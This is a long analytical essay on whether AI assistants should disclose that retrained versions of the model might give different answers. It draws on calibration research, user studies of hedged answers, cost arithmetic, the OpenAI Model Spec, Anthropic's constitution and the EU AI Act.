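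For retraining, the confidence score would become q, the model's estimate of the probability that its answer would flip, and the reward would become −(q − flip)², where flip is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. The developer should not add a bonus for stable answers, because it would teach the model to prefer answers that every version gives, including popular myths and vague replies. A marker during reasoning would be harder to adapt, because the developer would have to find the step at which versions diverge, and the versions may reason differently.

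### Keeping the answer fixed

Training a model to report whether retraining would flip its answers can change those answers. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the models' self-descriptions improved, but the improvement did not transfer broadly to other behaviours. The fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour, so they partly described what they had been like before. A retraining disclosure could go wrong in the same way if the developer measures flips against an answer that the newly trained model no longer gives.

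In Jenane and colleagues' design, training the uncertainty report cannot affect the answer, because the original model answers first and the software then switches on a separate adapter that produces only the report. *SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) also builds its targets from groups of repeated outputs and trains only the expression of uncertainty, not the full response.

The developer could instead show the model the retrained versions' answers. *SelfReflect* (2025) found that models could not describe the range of answers they might give, even after fine-tuning. But they could summarise that range faithfully when researchers sampled several answers and put them back into the prompt. By analogy, an assistant that saw the retrained versions' answers could tell the user that three of five gave another date. This would require no self-knowledge, but the developer would have to keep the versions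 running or store their answers to common questions.

### What text alone can verify

Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that someone who sees only a model's text cannot reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions. If they are right, a written retraining disclosure might seem worthless.

The first of their two proofs uses a question about a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. An honest model should report the study's conclusion in a possible world where the study exists, and decline to answer in one where it doesn't. Each correct response must have a probability of at least 1 − ε. A model that sees only the question must behave identically in both worlds, so the two probabilities would add up to at least 2(1 − ε). This is impossible when ε is below 0.5, because the total would exceed 1.

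The arithmetic is right, but the proof holds the model fixed whether or not the study exists. If the study exists, a real model's training data may describe it, and the model may answer differently as a result. The proof therefore applies only when the study's existence has not affected the model through training.

The second proof concerns a supervisor who lacks the resources to check whether a plausible statement is invented. The supervisor sees the same text and gives the same reward whether the statement is true or invented, so training cannot teach the model to behave differently in the two cases. Adding more judges who read only that text does not help. Mason and Anand limit this result to checks during deployment, because people who prepare training data can put far more effort into each example.

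The second proof mostly doesn't apply to retraining disclosure. A developer can check whether an answer changes in other versions of the model without knowing whether Dr Yamamoto exists, and can do this for thousands of questions before release. The developer can then score the model's written reports against the results. The argument still applies to individual users, who can't tell from a single warning whether it comes from a tested ability or is a stock phrase.

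In Mason and Anand's experiments on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, which means it tended to be higher for fabrications than for facts. Many of their questions were about people, diseases and events that do not exist. Kim and Kang's models of similar size averaged 0.70 on more ordinary questions, so the reversal probably depends on the kind of question.

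One paper recommends that providers publish the entropy of each token alongside the text. In its tests, entropy had an AUROC of 0.757. Checking the 30% of answers that entropy marked as most suspicious raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%, a modest advantage over the 87.6% from choosing answers by length alone. Entropy also failed on citations, because the models produced invented references more confidently than real ones. Publishing entropy would not be enough to show whether retraining would change an answer, because it describes only one version of the model. Outsiders would need answers from the other versions.

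Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that no test using only a model's answers and confidence scores can tell whether the model is well calibrated, because two models can produce identical outputs when only one is well calibrated. Neither a judge model nor repeated sampling can replace the correct answers. In a test of retraining disclosure, measured flips serve as the correct answers, so asking another model whether retraining would change the answer cannot replace them.

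Wang also shows that calibration is harder to check when errors are rare. Roughly, the smallest calibration difference that n random questions can reveal is

smallest visible difference ≈ (L × error rate / n)^(1/3)

Here L limits how quickly the calibration gap can change as stated confidence changes. With L = 1 and a 5% flip rate in place of the error rate, a test could detect differences of about 0.04 with 1,000 questions and about 0.02 with 10,000. These figures are only a guide because they leave out a constant factor. Wang finds that choosing which confidence levels to test, instead of drawing questions at random, makes the check much more efficient.

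### Who can run the test, and how long it stays valid

Only the developer of a commercial model can retrain it, because nobody else has the data and the full training recipe. Based on the Olmo team's figures, five complete new training runs of a 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $13.75 million. Repeating only post-training five times would cost about $2.2 million if that stage uses the same number of processors. Asking the questions would cost far less, since putting 1,000 questions to six models, 21 times each, requires only 126,000 short answers.

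Small models could help a developer find test questions whose answers are likely to change with retraining. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes training nine small draft models, three on each of three separate parts of the data, and measuring how much they disagree. However, small models may also disagree about facts that every version of a large model gets right.

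Outside researchers could run the whole test on public models. The Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families all include models that differ only in their seeds. Researchers could give each version the same post-training, so that it answers questions like an assistant, and then follow the six steps. For a commercial model, the developer could make the retrained versions available online, and an auditor could send them questions the developer had not seen. The auditor would not need the weights.

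Any result applies only to the model the developer tested. Wang describes calibration checks as having a half-life, equal to the error an auditor can tolerate divided by the rate at which calibration drifts. If the auditor can tolerate five percentage points of error and calibration worsens by one point a month, the check lasts five months. A single update can make a retraining disclosure out of date, because it may change the answer the disclosure refers to.

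Suppose two of five retrained versions gave 1893 as the year a play opened and three gave 1897. If the deployed model answers 1893, the flip rate is 0.6. If a minor update changes its answer to 1897, the flip rate falls to 0.4, which the developer can calculate from the stored answers without training anything. If a new release uses different data or a different training method, the old versions no longer represent plausible retrainings of the model, and the developer has to train new ones.

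## How people respond to statements of uncertainty

Even an accurate retraining disclosure is of little use if people ignore or misunderstand it. Researchers do not seem to have tested one on users. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how people respond to ordinary hedges, to explanations of why an AI system is unsure, and to learning that equally good models disagree.

### Hedged answers and plain ones

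In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's replies to 106 questions about obscure capital cities. Participants saw only the opening words of each reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". They relied on nearly 90% of the replies that sounded certain and about 10% of the hedged ones. They also relied on nearly 90% of the plain replies, which expressed neither confidence nor doubt.

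If an assistant discloses that retraining would change some of its answers, users may assume that the rest are reliable, even those that every version of the model gets wrong.

In further experiments, Zhou and colleagues had new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds and told them after each round whether they had chosen correctly. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, players chose correctly 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, although the AI's wording was accurate from then on. A third group saw five hedged answers that were correct, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 98%. Overconfidence therefore hurt players' choices for longer than unnecessary hedging did. However, the groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants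 to exclude careless ones.

Feedback of this kind could soon lead users to ignore accurate disclosures about retraining. Users can find out whether a date was right, but they never see what another version would have answered, so an accurate disclosure on a correct answer looks like a false alarm. In the image-hallucination experiment described earlier, nearly three quarters of the warnings would have been on correct answers.

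In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedges affect people who can check an answer. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Three groups also saw answers from an AI that was wrong on half the questions. One of these groups saw only answers without hedges. For the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person for one group ("I'm not sure, but") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but").

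| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Some first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with plain answers. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong. They could still help because the AI was wrong so often that relying on it less was a good idea overall. If an assistant were right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers.

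People in the first-person group also did about as well on unhedged answers (73.6% correct) as on hedged ones (75.7%), which suggests that the hedges made them warier of the whole system. A retraining disclosure could have the same effect, so users might make better decisions after seeing it even if it appeared on answers that didn't warrant it.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants why they thought the AI had expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer the question, for example because its sources conflicted. A few suspected that the hedges were meant to avoid liability or make the AI seem more human. About 21% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. "A retrained version of me might disagree" is also in the first person, so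 users may well take it as an admission of weakness. It is unclear whether they would understand that it concerns training.

### Recognising a wrong answer and correcting it

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's own uncertainty reaches the reader in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each of 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. With the models' default explanations, participants' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than chance (0.5). The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation of what retraining means could therefore increase trust in the answer it is supposed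 to qualify.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

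Kim and colleagues' participants could look things up, whereas these participants had only their own knowledge and the model's explanation. That probably accounts for much of the difference. A user who learns that retraining might change the model's answer about when an obscure play opened cannot do much with the warning unless they can check the date.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. People who use today's more accurate assistants every day may react differently, perhaps by paying less attention to caveats.

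### Words, numbers and reasons for doubt

A retraining disclosure can be vague ("might disagree") or numerical ("two of five retrained versions gave another year"). *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared these two styles in five experiments with 5,780 participants. Participants read about figures such as UK unemployment, migration or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

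Across the four online experiments, the range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence reduced it by 0.55. The sentence also reduced trust in the source by 0.21, while the range hardly reduced it. In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, a range made the unemployment rate seem slightly less certain but did not measurably reduce trust.

These results favour giving users a number. Part of the difference may be that the sentence was vaguer and left readers to imagine how far off the figure might be. Lower trust is also sometimes warranted, for example when half the retrained versions give another date.

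People may learn little from a number on its own. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around a figure, participants judged the figure about equally uncertain, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. Someone who reads that 40% of retrained versions of a model would answer differently may likewise need to know whether 40% is unusual.

All of these statements concerned lack of knowledge. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, examined whether it matters if people attribute an AI's uncertainty to ignorance or to chance. Eighty people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw an AI's price range for each and could then revise their estimates. Half had learned that the ranges reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge, and half that they reflected natural variation in house prices. The researchers measured reliance as

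weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Participants relied less on the AI's estimate when its range was wider, but the stated reason for the uncertainty made no significant difference. The study measured reliance by how far participants moved from their first guess toward the middle of the AI's range. For example, someone who first guesses $200,000, sees a range centered on $300,000 and moves to $280,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.8.

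*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) did find a difference when 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. Both kinds of uncertainty reduced their reliance on the AI, but uncertainty due to chance reduced it more than uncertainty due to gaps in the model's knowledge. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, the weak trend was in the opposite direction, with knowledge gaps reducing reliance more as the ranges widened. So it is hard to predict whether users would take doubt about the model more seriously than doubt about the world.

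Phrasing can also affect which kind of doubt people think of. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, statements of confidence tended to prompt thoughts about missing knowledge, while statements of likelihood prompted thoughts about chance. "There is a 40% chance that a retrained version would disagree" might lead a user to attribute the disagreement to chance, when the cause is that the training text barely mentioned the play.

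### Telling people that equally good models disagree

The closest evidence on the content of a retraining disclosure concerns predictive multiplicity. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 358 US adults about it in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*. Each participant considered one of eight uses of AI, which the researchers had chosen using ratings from 199 other people.

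| Decision | Stakes | Uncertainty of the task | Effect on those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a preventive health care plan | High | High | Reward |
| Job probation based on employee monitoring | High | High | Punishment |
| Detecting tumours in medical images | High | Low | Reward |
| Tax audit | High | Low | Punishment |
| Airline seat upgrade | Low | High | Reward |
| Rebooking passengers from an overfull flight | Low | High | Punishment |
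| Early access to an app with discounts | Low | Low | Reward |
| Removing fake or spam reviews | Low | Low | Punishment |

Participants first read a short lesson explaining that equally good models can make different mistakes. They then read about an AI system that usually agreed with human experts, and rated four statements about it on a seven-point scale. Two statements were about its decisions, such as whether they would be good, and two were about whether using it was appropriate. Participants then learned that a second model agreed with the experts just as often but disagreed with the first model in some cases, and they rated the same statements again.

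The average rating did not change significantly (p = 0.70), whatever the stakes, the uncertainty or the kind of outcome. But ratings of the system's decisions fell slightly, by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use rose slightly, by 0.13. People seem to have become a little more doubtful about the system's results without wanting to abandon it. This split comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

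The survey may well understate how much such news matters. Participants had already read that multiplicity is common before they gave their first ratings, so the comparison measures only the effect of learning that it applied to this system. No group rated the system twice without the news, so the survey can't show how much ratings would have drifted anyway. Most importantly for retraining disclosure, no participant learned that their own decision depended on the choice of model, as a user would from a disclosure attached to their own answer. Meyer and colleagues expect that learning this would lower ratings of fairness.

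Participants had much clearer views about what to do when two models disagree. They chose between pairs of remedies, some of which carried a small cost such as $5 on a plane ticket. There were six possible remedies, although not every scenario offered all of them:

- let a human expert decide
- train a more complex model and use its decision
- keep the original model's decision
- give the person the favourable outcome
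- give the person the unfavourable outcome
- choose at random

Participants picked the human expert 79.5% of the times it was offered, and even more often when the stakes were high. They picked the random choice only 27.9% of the time. They also generally disliked keeping the original model's decision, but they preferred it to a random one. The original decision and a random one are about equally arbitrary for someone who faces a single decision, so participants may have valued predictability or the appearance of a reason.

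An AI assistant that answers from one training run is in effect keeping the original model's decision. It rarely has an expert on hand, but it can refer the user to one or to a reliable source. Meyer and colleagues recommend that developers publish the share of cases where equally good models disagree. But the survey did not include disclosure among its six remedies, so it does not show whether people would want disclosure or be satisfied with it.

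### An experiment on the disclosure itself

None of these studies shows how users would interpret "a retrained version of me might disagree". Some might conclude that the answer is probably wrong, others that a newer model would correct it, or that asking again would produce a different reply. A user who expects a different reply may repeat the question, get the same answer five times and trust it more than before.

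A direct test would give four groups the same answers with different caveats. For the play whose opening year varies between versions, they might read:

| | No retraining disclosure | Retraining disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **No confidence figure** | "It opened in 1893." | "It opened in 1893. About half of my retrained versions would give another year." |
| **Confidence figure** | "It opened in 1893. I am 95% sure." | "It opened in 1893. I am 95% sure, but about half of my retrained versions would give another year." |

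The developer would first have to measure how often retraining changes each answer. The questions should include some that each version answers confidently but differently, and some about popular myths that every version repeats, to test whether users take the absence of a warning as evidence that an answer is true. A fifth group should see the same number of disclosures on randomly chosen answers. If this group does as well as the group that sees accurate disclosures, the benefit comes from general caution, as it may have in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

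Suppose users can either accept each answer or look it up. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Looking it up always gives the correct answer but deducts 4 points, leaving 6. Accepting then scores higher on average only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. Suppose also that 90 of 100 answers are stable and right 95% of the time, while the other 10 are unstable and right half the time.

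| What users look up | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 810 |
| Exactly the 10 unstable answers | 870 |
| 70% of the unstable answers and 20% of the stable ones | 798 |
| 70% of the unstable answers and 5% of the stable ones | about 839 |

The third row uses the hit and false-alarm rates from the earlier example of warnings based on one model. Users who followed these warnings would do slightly worse than users who saw none, because needless checks would cost more than avoiding mistakes would save. The result depends on the price of checking, so the researchers should vary that price.

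If the disclosure raised the share of good decisions from 70% to 75%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,250 decisions per group. If each person answered 40 questions, that would require at least 32 people per group, and realistically several times as many, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

Moral and political questions need a different measure because there are no agreed answers to score users against. Researchers could randomly assign users to two versions of a model that defend opposite verdicts, show the disclosure to half of each group, and ask everyone their own view afterwards. If the disclosure works, the two groups' views should be closer together among users who saw it than among those who didn't. The researchers could also count how many users ask for the best case for the other side.

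## Arguments for and against disclosure

The main argument for retraining disclosure has four premises:

1. Some of an assistant's answers depend on arbitrary features of its training.
2. Users would act differently if they knew which answers these were.
3. The model or its developer can find this out accurately enough.
4. If the model or its developer knows something about an answer that would change what the user does, one of them should say so, unless saying it does more harm than good.

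It follows that users should hear when retraining would probably, or might well, change an answer. Much of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, which is easy to leave unstated. Someone can accept that an answer is arbitrary, that users would care and that the developer knows, and still think a warning would make things worse.

### Do answers depend on arbitrary features of training?

The first premise holds if retraining would change even some of a model's answers, and the evidence from small models and software updates includes many examples. Nobody has published how often this happens with a current assistant, so the premise may apply to a large or small share of its answers.

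One objection to disclosure is that every answer depends on training, so saying so is uninformative. An untrained model could not even name the capital of France. But a retraining disclosure makes a narrower claim, that the answer would change within a named set of plausible retrainings. Any competent retrained version would still name Paris, so that answer would not need the disclosure. Yona and colleagues similarly argue that users learn nothing from ordinary expressions of doubt if a model hedges uniformly. The objection therefore works against a caveat on every answer, but not against one that appears only on unstable answers.

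Another objection is that arbitrariness may be harmless. In their review of research on multiplicity, Ganesh and colleagues describe an argument by Creel and Hellman (2022) that arbitrariness in hiring is not in itself a legal or moral wrong. Creel and Hellman worry more about a whole sector using the same system, because an applicant rejected by one employer would then be rejected by all of them. But Ganesh and colleagues also borrow the example of a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin, which almost everyone would find intolerable. They conclude that arbitrariness matters most where people have no equivalent opportunity elsewhere. A defendant can't switch to another judge the way a job applicant can try another company.

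A user who asks an assistant for a date can easily try another source, but a developer usually gives everyone the same version of the assistant. Suppose half the versions that retraining could plausibly produce date a play's opening to 1893 and half to 1897. If each user had a random version, people who compared notes would soon notice the conflict. Because they share one version, they all read 1893, and a user who checks with a colleague gets the same date. A disclosure would warn them that this agreement is very weak evidence that the date is right.

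### When a second opinion helps

Suppose an assistant answers yes to two questions, each with 70% confidence. Its confidence is calibrated, so answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

The first question is whether it will rain at a village fair next month, and every version of the model gives rain a probability of 70%. The second is whether the architect of the railway station also designed the library. Each version gives its own answer a probability close to 100%, but the versions disagree on the answer. The developer has lowered the displayed figure to 70% because such answers are right about 70% of the time.

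On the rain question, another version will also say yes with 70% confidence, and the user learns nothing. On the library question, suppose that each version is right 70% of the time and that versions make their mistakes independently. Two versions are then both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they agree, the chance that they are right is

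0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84

| | Rain at the fair | Architect of the library |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the user sees | 70% | 70% |
| Chance that a second version agrees | 100% | 58% |
| Chance of being right if it agrees | 70% | 84% |
| Chance of being right if it disagrees | (does not happen) | 50% |

A retraining disclosure can show the user where a second version would help, unlike the confidence figure, which is the same for both questions.

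Real versions of a model share some of their mistakes, which makes the second opinion less valuable. If their errors had a correlation of about 0.375, like those of the two graders described earlier, agreement on the library question would raise the chance of being right only to 77%.

Whether that is enough depends on what else the user can do. Under the scoring used earlier, a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and looking the answer up leaves 6, so the user should look up anything less than 80% certain. If the two versions make independent mistakes, their agreement raises certainty above 80%, and the second version raises the average score from 6 to about 6.5. At the more realistic 77%, the user has to look up the architect anyway, so consulting the second version wastes time. If looking things up left 5 points instead of 6, the threshold would be 75% and the second version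 would be useful again. The benefit is therefore small, and it disappears when a reliable source is easy to consult.

### Does a calibrated probability already cover this?

The strongest objection to the second premise is that a calibrated 70% already includes the doubt about training. This is correct for a user who has to decide immediately. Hoarau's proof, described earlier, implies that a bet on the library at 70% is exactly as good as a bet on rain at 70%.

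The objection that a stated probability already includes this doubt is weaker when the user has time to find out more, because the best next step at 70% confidence can depend on where the doubt comes from. It also depends on the probability being calibrated, and current assistants often don't give calibrated ones. On moral questions, there may be no probability of being right that could include the doubt.

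The objection holds for the rain question, where disclosing that retraining would change the answer serves no purpose. Ganesh and colleagues likewise think that looking at alternative models adds little when noise in the world limits what anyone could predict.

In practice, most users have no second version to ask. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Users can ask another company's model, whose mistakes probably overlap less with those of the first. But Ganesh and colleagues warn that developers who follow the same conventions produce models that behave alike, so two companies' models can still make the same mistake.

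If the developer runs several versions itself, it can also use them to improve the answer. Combining models is an old way to reduce instability, and the majority answer of several versions changes less often than a single version's answer. An assistant can also look the date up. Yona and colleagues describe awareness of uncertainty as a "control layer" that determines when an assistant should search and how far to trust what it finds. A user who receives the opening date from the theatre's own records doesn't need to know what other versions would have guessed. When a developer has the resources to fix the answer to a factual question, doing so is better than warning about it.

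Combining versions is less attractive for value judgements. If 51% of versions answer that eating meat is wrong, an assistant that uses the majority answer will give it every time, and users will never learn that the versions were almost evenly split.

### Honesty about how settled an answer is

Some people would want disclosure even if it rarely changed what users did, because an unqualified answer suggests the matter is settled. Yona and colleagues compare a trustworthy assistant to a doctor, who doesn't know everything but whom patients trust to distinguish a diagnosis from a hypothesis.

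A model that is confident that the correct date is 1893 is not lying when it gives that date. But if its developer has tested five other versions and three of them gave 1897, letting the model state 1893 without qualification makes the date seem more certain to users than the tests suggest. The argument from honesty therefore applies more to developers than to models.

A duty to disclose only known instability would reward developers for not testing, because a developer who never tests has nothing to disclose. Anyone who takes the argument for this duty seriously should also want developers to test, at least on the kinds of question where users are likely to rely on the answer.

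When a model gives an opinion, honesty also includes disclosing where the opinion came from. A user who learns that half of the model's retrained versions defend the opposite view has the same reason to pause as someone who learns that one of their own convictions is an accident of upbringing.

### The right to contest a decision

Arbitrariness is more serious when a model's output decides what happens to someone. Marx and colleagues argue that a person may have grounds to contest a prediction if an equally good model would have reversed it. They point out that if nobody looks for such models, luck determines the person's outcome. A developer could even exploit the choice between equally good models, for example by picking the one that is least accurate for a particular group.

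Explanations can be arbitrary too. Two credit models that perform equally well may give a rejected borrower contradictory reasons. Ganesh and colleagues add that advice on how to qualify next time may stop working when the lender updates its model. A borrower who pays off a debt because the explanation mentioned it could be refused again for a different reason.

This argument depends on a right to appeal, so it doesn't cover most conversations with an assistant, such as one about the date of a play. It does apply when a bank, school or employer uses a language model to assess people, though the person who needs the disclosure usually isn't the user. When a loan officer reads the model's text, the applicant won't see a caveat in it unless somebody passes it on.

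### Can anyone know it well enough?

One objection to the third premise is that a model asked about retraining may be guessing. Models have done poorly at predicting how even a changed prompt would affect their answers, and nobody seems to have tested their predictions about retraining.

The developer can check the model's warnings against retrained versions instead of relying on the model's introspection. If nobody has run that check, the model should not present a warning as established fact.

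Even a thorough test covers only a few thousand questions, and users will ask millions of others. A developer will therefore mostly know how often retraining changes answers to a kind of question, rather than to a particular one. If 40% of the assistant's answers about the opening dates of little-known plays changed between versions, it can fairly warn that its answer about a similar date might change too. But it can't say that three of five versions gave 1897 unless those versions answered that question.

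The disclosure must also be worded accurately. On a yes-or-no question, "a retrained version would probably disagree" is true only if most retrained versions give the other answer. If 70% of versions share the deployed model's answer, the assistant can say only that a retrained version might well disagree. A developer who finds that most versions contradict the deployed model should first check its answer, since one of the two answers must be wrong.

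Weak signals are a better basis for adding a disclosure than for refusing to answer, because with a disclosure the user still gets the answer. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting a 25% error rate to 5% by withholding answers also withheld about 28% of the correct ones when AUROC was 0.85. The loss became negligible only at 0.95 or more. Those figures are for signals of error, but an assistant that declined to give every answer it thought unstable would face the same trade-off.

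### Could a warning do more harm than good?

People may stop reading a caveat they see often. Developers are also under pressure to remove caveats. In March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that it said would reduce unnecessary caveats and other phrasing that interrupts a conversation. A retraining disclosure would have to be useful enough to justify such an interruption.

A more serious worry is that answers without a warning will seem reliable, even when they are popular myths that every version of the model repeats. In the experiments described earlier, people relied on plain answers almost as much as on confident ones.

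Disclosure helps a user catch errors only if enough of them are among the answers the model flags. Suppose 50 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a careful user checks 200 answers at random. The user will catch about 10 errors and miss 40. Now suppose the assistant accurately discloses that retraining would change 60 of its answers, and the user checks only those. If they include 20 of the errors, the user misses 30 and does less than a third of the work. If they include only 5, the user misses 45, which is more than with random checks.

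In general, a user who switches to checking only flagged answers catches more errors if

share of errors that are unstable > share of answers the user used to check

The evidence is mixed on what share of errors occur in answers that retraining would change. In the image-hallucination experiment, about half of one model's errors were on items where the runs differed. But in the much larger comparison by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, disagreement between seeds accounted for only 5% to 15% of the avoidable loss in predicting text. Although this figure measures loss rather than wrong answers, it suggests that most errors could persist after retraining. If they do, a user who already checks a fifth of an assistant's answers might be worse off with warnings, even if every warning were accurate.

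An assistant could reduce this risk by also stating its ordinary confidence, and by never offering stability as a reason to believe an answer.

### Choosing when to disclose

The drawbacks of disclosure depend heavily on how often it appears. The table compares five policies over 1,000 answers, 50 of which retraining would change. Policies that need a signal use the one from the earlier example, which flags 70% of unstable answers and 20% of stable ones. The comparison also assumes that one answer in ten is high-stakes, that the user asks about one answer in fifty, and that both groups are typical of the whole.

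| Policy | Warnings | Warnings on answers that retraining would change |
|---|---|---|
| Always disclose | 1,000 | 50 |
| Disclose when the signal passes a threshold | 225 | 35 |
| Use the same signal, but only in high-stakes matters | about 23 | 3 or 4 |
| Disclose only on request | 4 or 5 | fewer than 1 |
| Developer publishes flip rates | 0 | 0 |

Always disclosing is the easiest policy to run but the least useful. ChatGPT already shows a general disclaimer that asks users to check important facts, whatever the model has said. OpenAI (2025) mentions it in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. With a second permanent notice, about retraining, users might learn that other versions exist, but they couldn't use it to work out which answers to doubt.

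With a threshold, the developer has to decide how unstable is unstable enough. A user should check an answer when

chance of error × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

In the points example, a mistake scores 20 points less than a right answer and checking deducts 4 points, so checking is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 20%. If the developer treats the flip rate as a rough minimum for the chance of error, it should warn at flip rates above 20%. For a question about the dose of a medicine, a mistake might lose 400 points, which would lower the threshold to 1%. A disclosure policy should therefore set the threshold according to the stakes.

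The developer cannot apply a 1% threshold to individual questions, however, because it would need about 300 versions of the model that all agreed to be 95% confident that the flip rate was below 1%. On the most serious matters, the assistant should send the user to a reliable source whether or not anyone has detected instability.

On legal, medical and financial topics, OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec asks the assistant to provide information without definitive advice, with a short disclaimer or a suggestion to seek professional help where appropriate. In one of its examples, a user gets dizzy on standing up. Simply announcing the diagnosis breaks the rule, while a good reply names the typical cause, mentions others and says when to consult a doctor. A retraining disclosure would add little to that reply.

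Contested questions need a different rule because people don't agree on how bad a mistake would be. Disclosure on these questions is meant to prompt users to hear the other side. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the rules in the February 2025 version. An assistant that follows such a rule will often set out several positions without giving a verdict that retraining could reverse, although retraining might still change which arguments it selects. Disclosure matters most when a user presses for a verdict and gets one.

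Disclosing only on request avoids clutter. If a user asks whether another version would agree, the assistant should answer honestly, and without test results it should say that it doesn't know. But Marx and colleagues observe that the people affected by models are largely unaware that alternative models might treat them differently, so the users who would benefit most from disclosure are unlikely to ask for it.

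If the developer publishes this information, the model doesn't have to predict how retraining would change its answers. With each release, the developer could report how often retraining changed the model's answers on each topic, say which retrainings it tested, and let auditors repeat the measurements. Researchers and businesses would use these figures, but few ordinary users would remember them while reading an answer.

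Developers could also manipulate a published flip rate. Ganesh and colleagues warn that once a broad principle becomes a metric, developers can search among good models for one that scores well without satisfying the principle. A developer could lower its flip rate by training every version to give the same vague reply, so it should also publish accuracy and the share of evasive answers.

Publication and spoken warnings work best together, because published tests are the only evidence outsiders would have that the spoken warnings mean anything.

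### What developers ask of their models

Current rules for assistants deal with ordinary uncertainty. Mowshowitz's list includes "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines in the February 2025 Model Spec. Under its rule of thumb, the assistant should communicate uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. This guideline is close to the fourth premise of the argument for disclosure, but it concerned the reliability of answers and did not mention other training runs.

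Guidelines have the least authority of any instruction in the Model Spec. In September 2025, OpenAI set the order, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline, where "developer" means a business that builds on OpenAI's models. A business that wanted a brisk assistant could therefore tell it not to express doubt, as long as this didn't break the higher-level rules against deception.

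OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. A rule on retraining disclosure would fit under that title. Even an explicit rule would not guarantee disclosure, since OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a framework in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) and as an outline of intended behaviour in the release notes.

The Model Spec's fairness rule concerns consistency within one model, so it does not cover arbitrary differences between versions. In OpenAI's example, a user submits the same proof twice, once under the name Mike and once under the name Maria, and the assistant should give both the same score. If one version gave both proofs 5 out of 5 and a retrained version gave both 4, each would satisfy the rule, even though the students' marks would depend on which version their teacher used.

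In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence, and to share relevant information unless other considerations outweigh doing so. One could infer that Claude should mention a measured flip rate when it would affect a user's decision. Anthropic does not draw that inference in the constitution, and Claude could mention the rate only if someone had measured it and made the result available.

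### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring disclosure, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include some systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. A language model that an employer uses to filter job applications may be high-risk, but an assistant that dates an obscure play is not.

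The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Three sets of duties for providers matter here:

- Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life.
- Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation for the authorities, including the degrees of accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used.
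- Article 13 requires instructions for deployers, including, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific persons or groups of persons.

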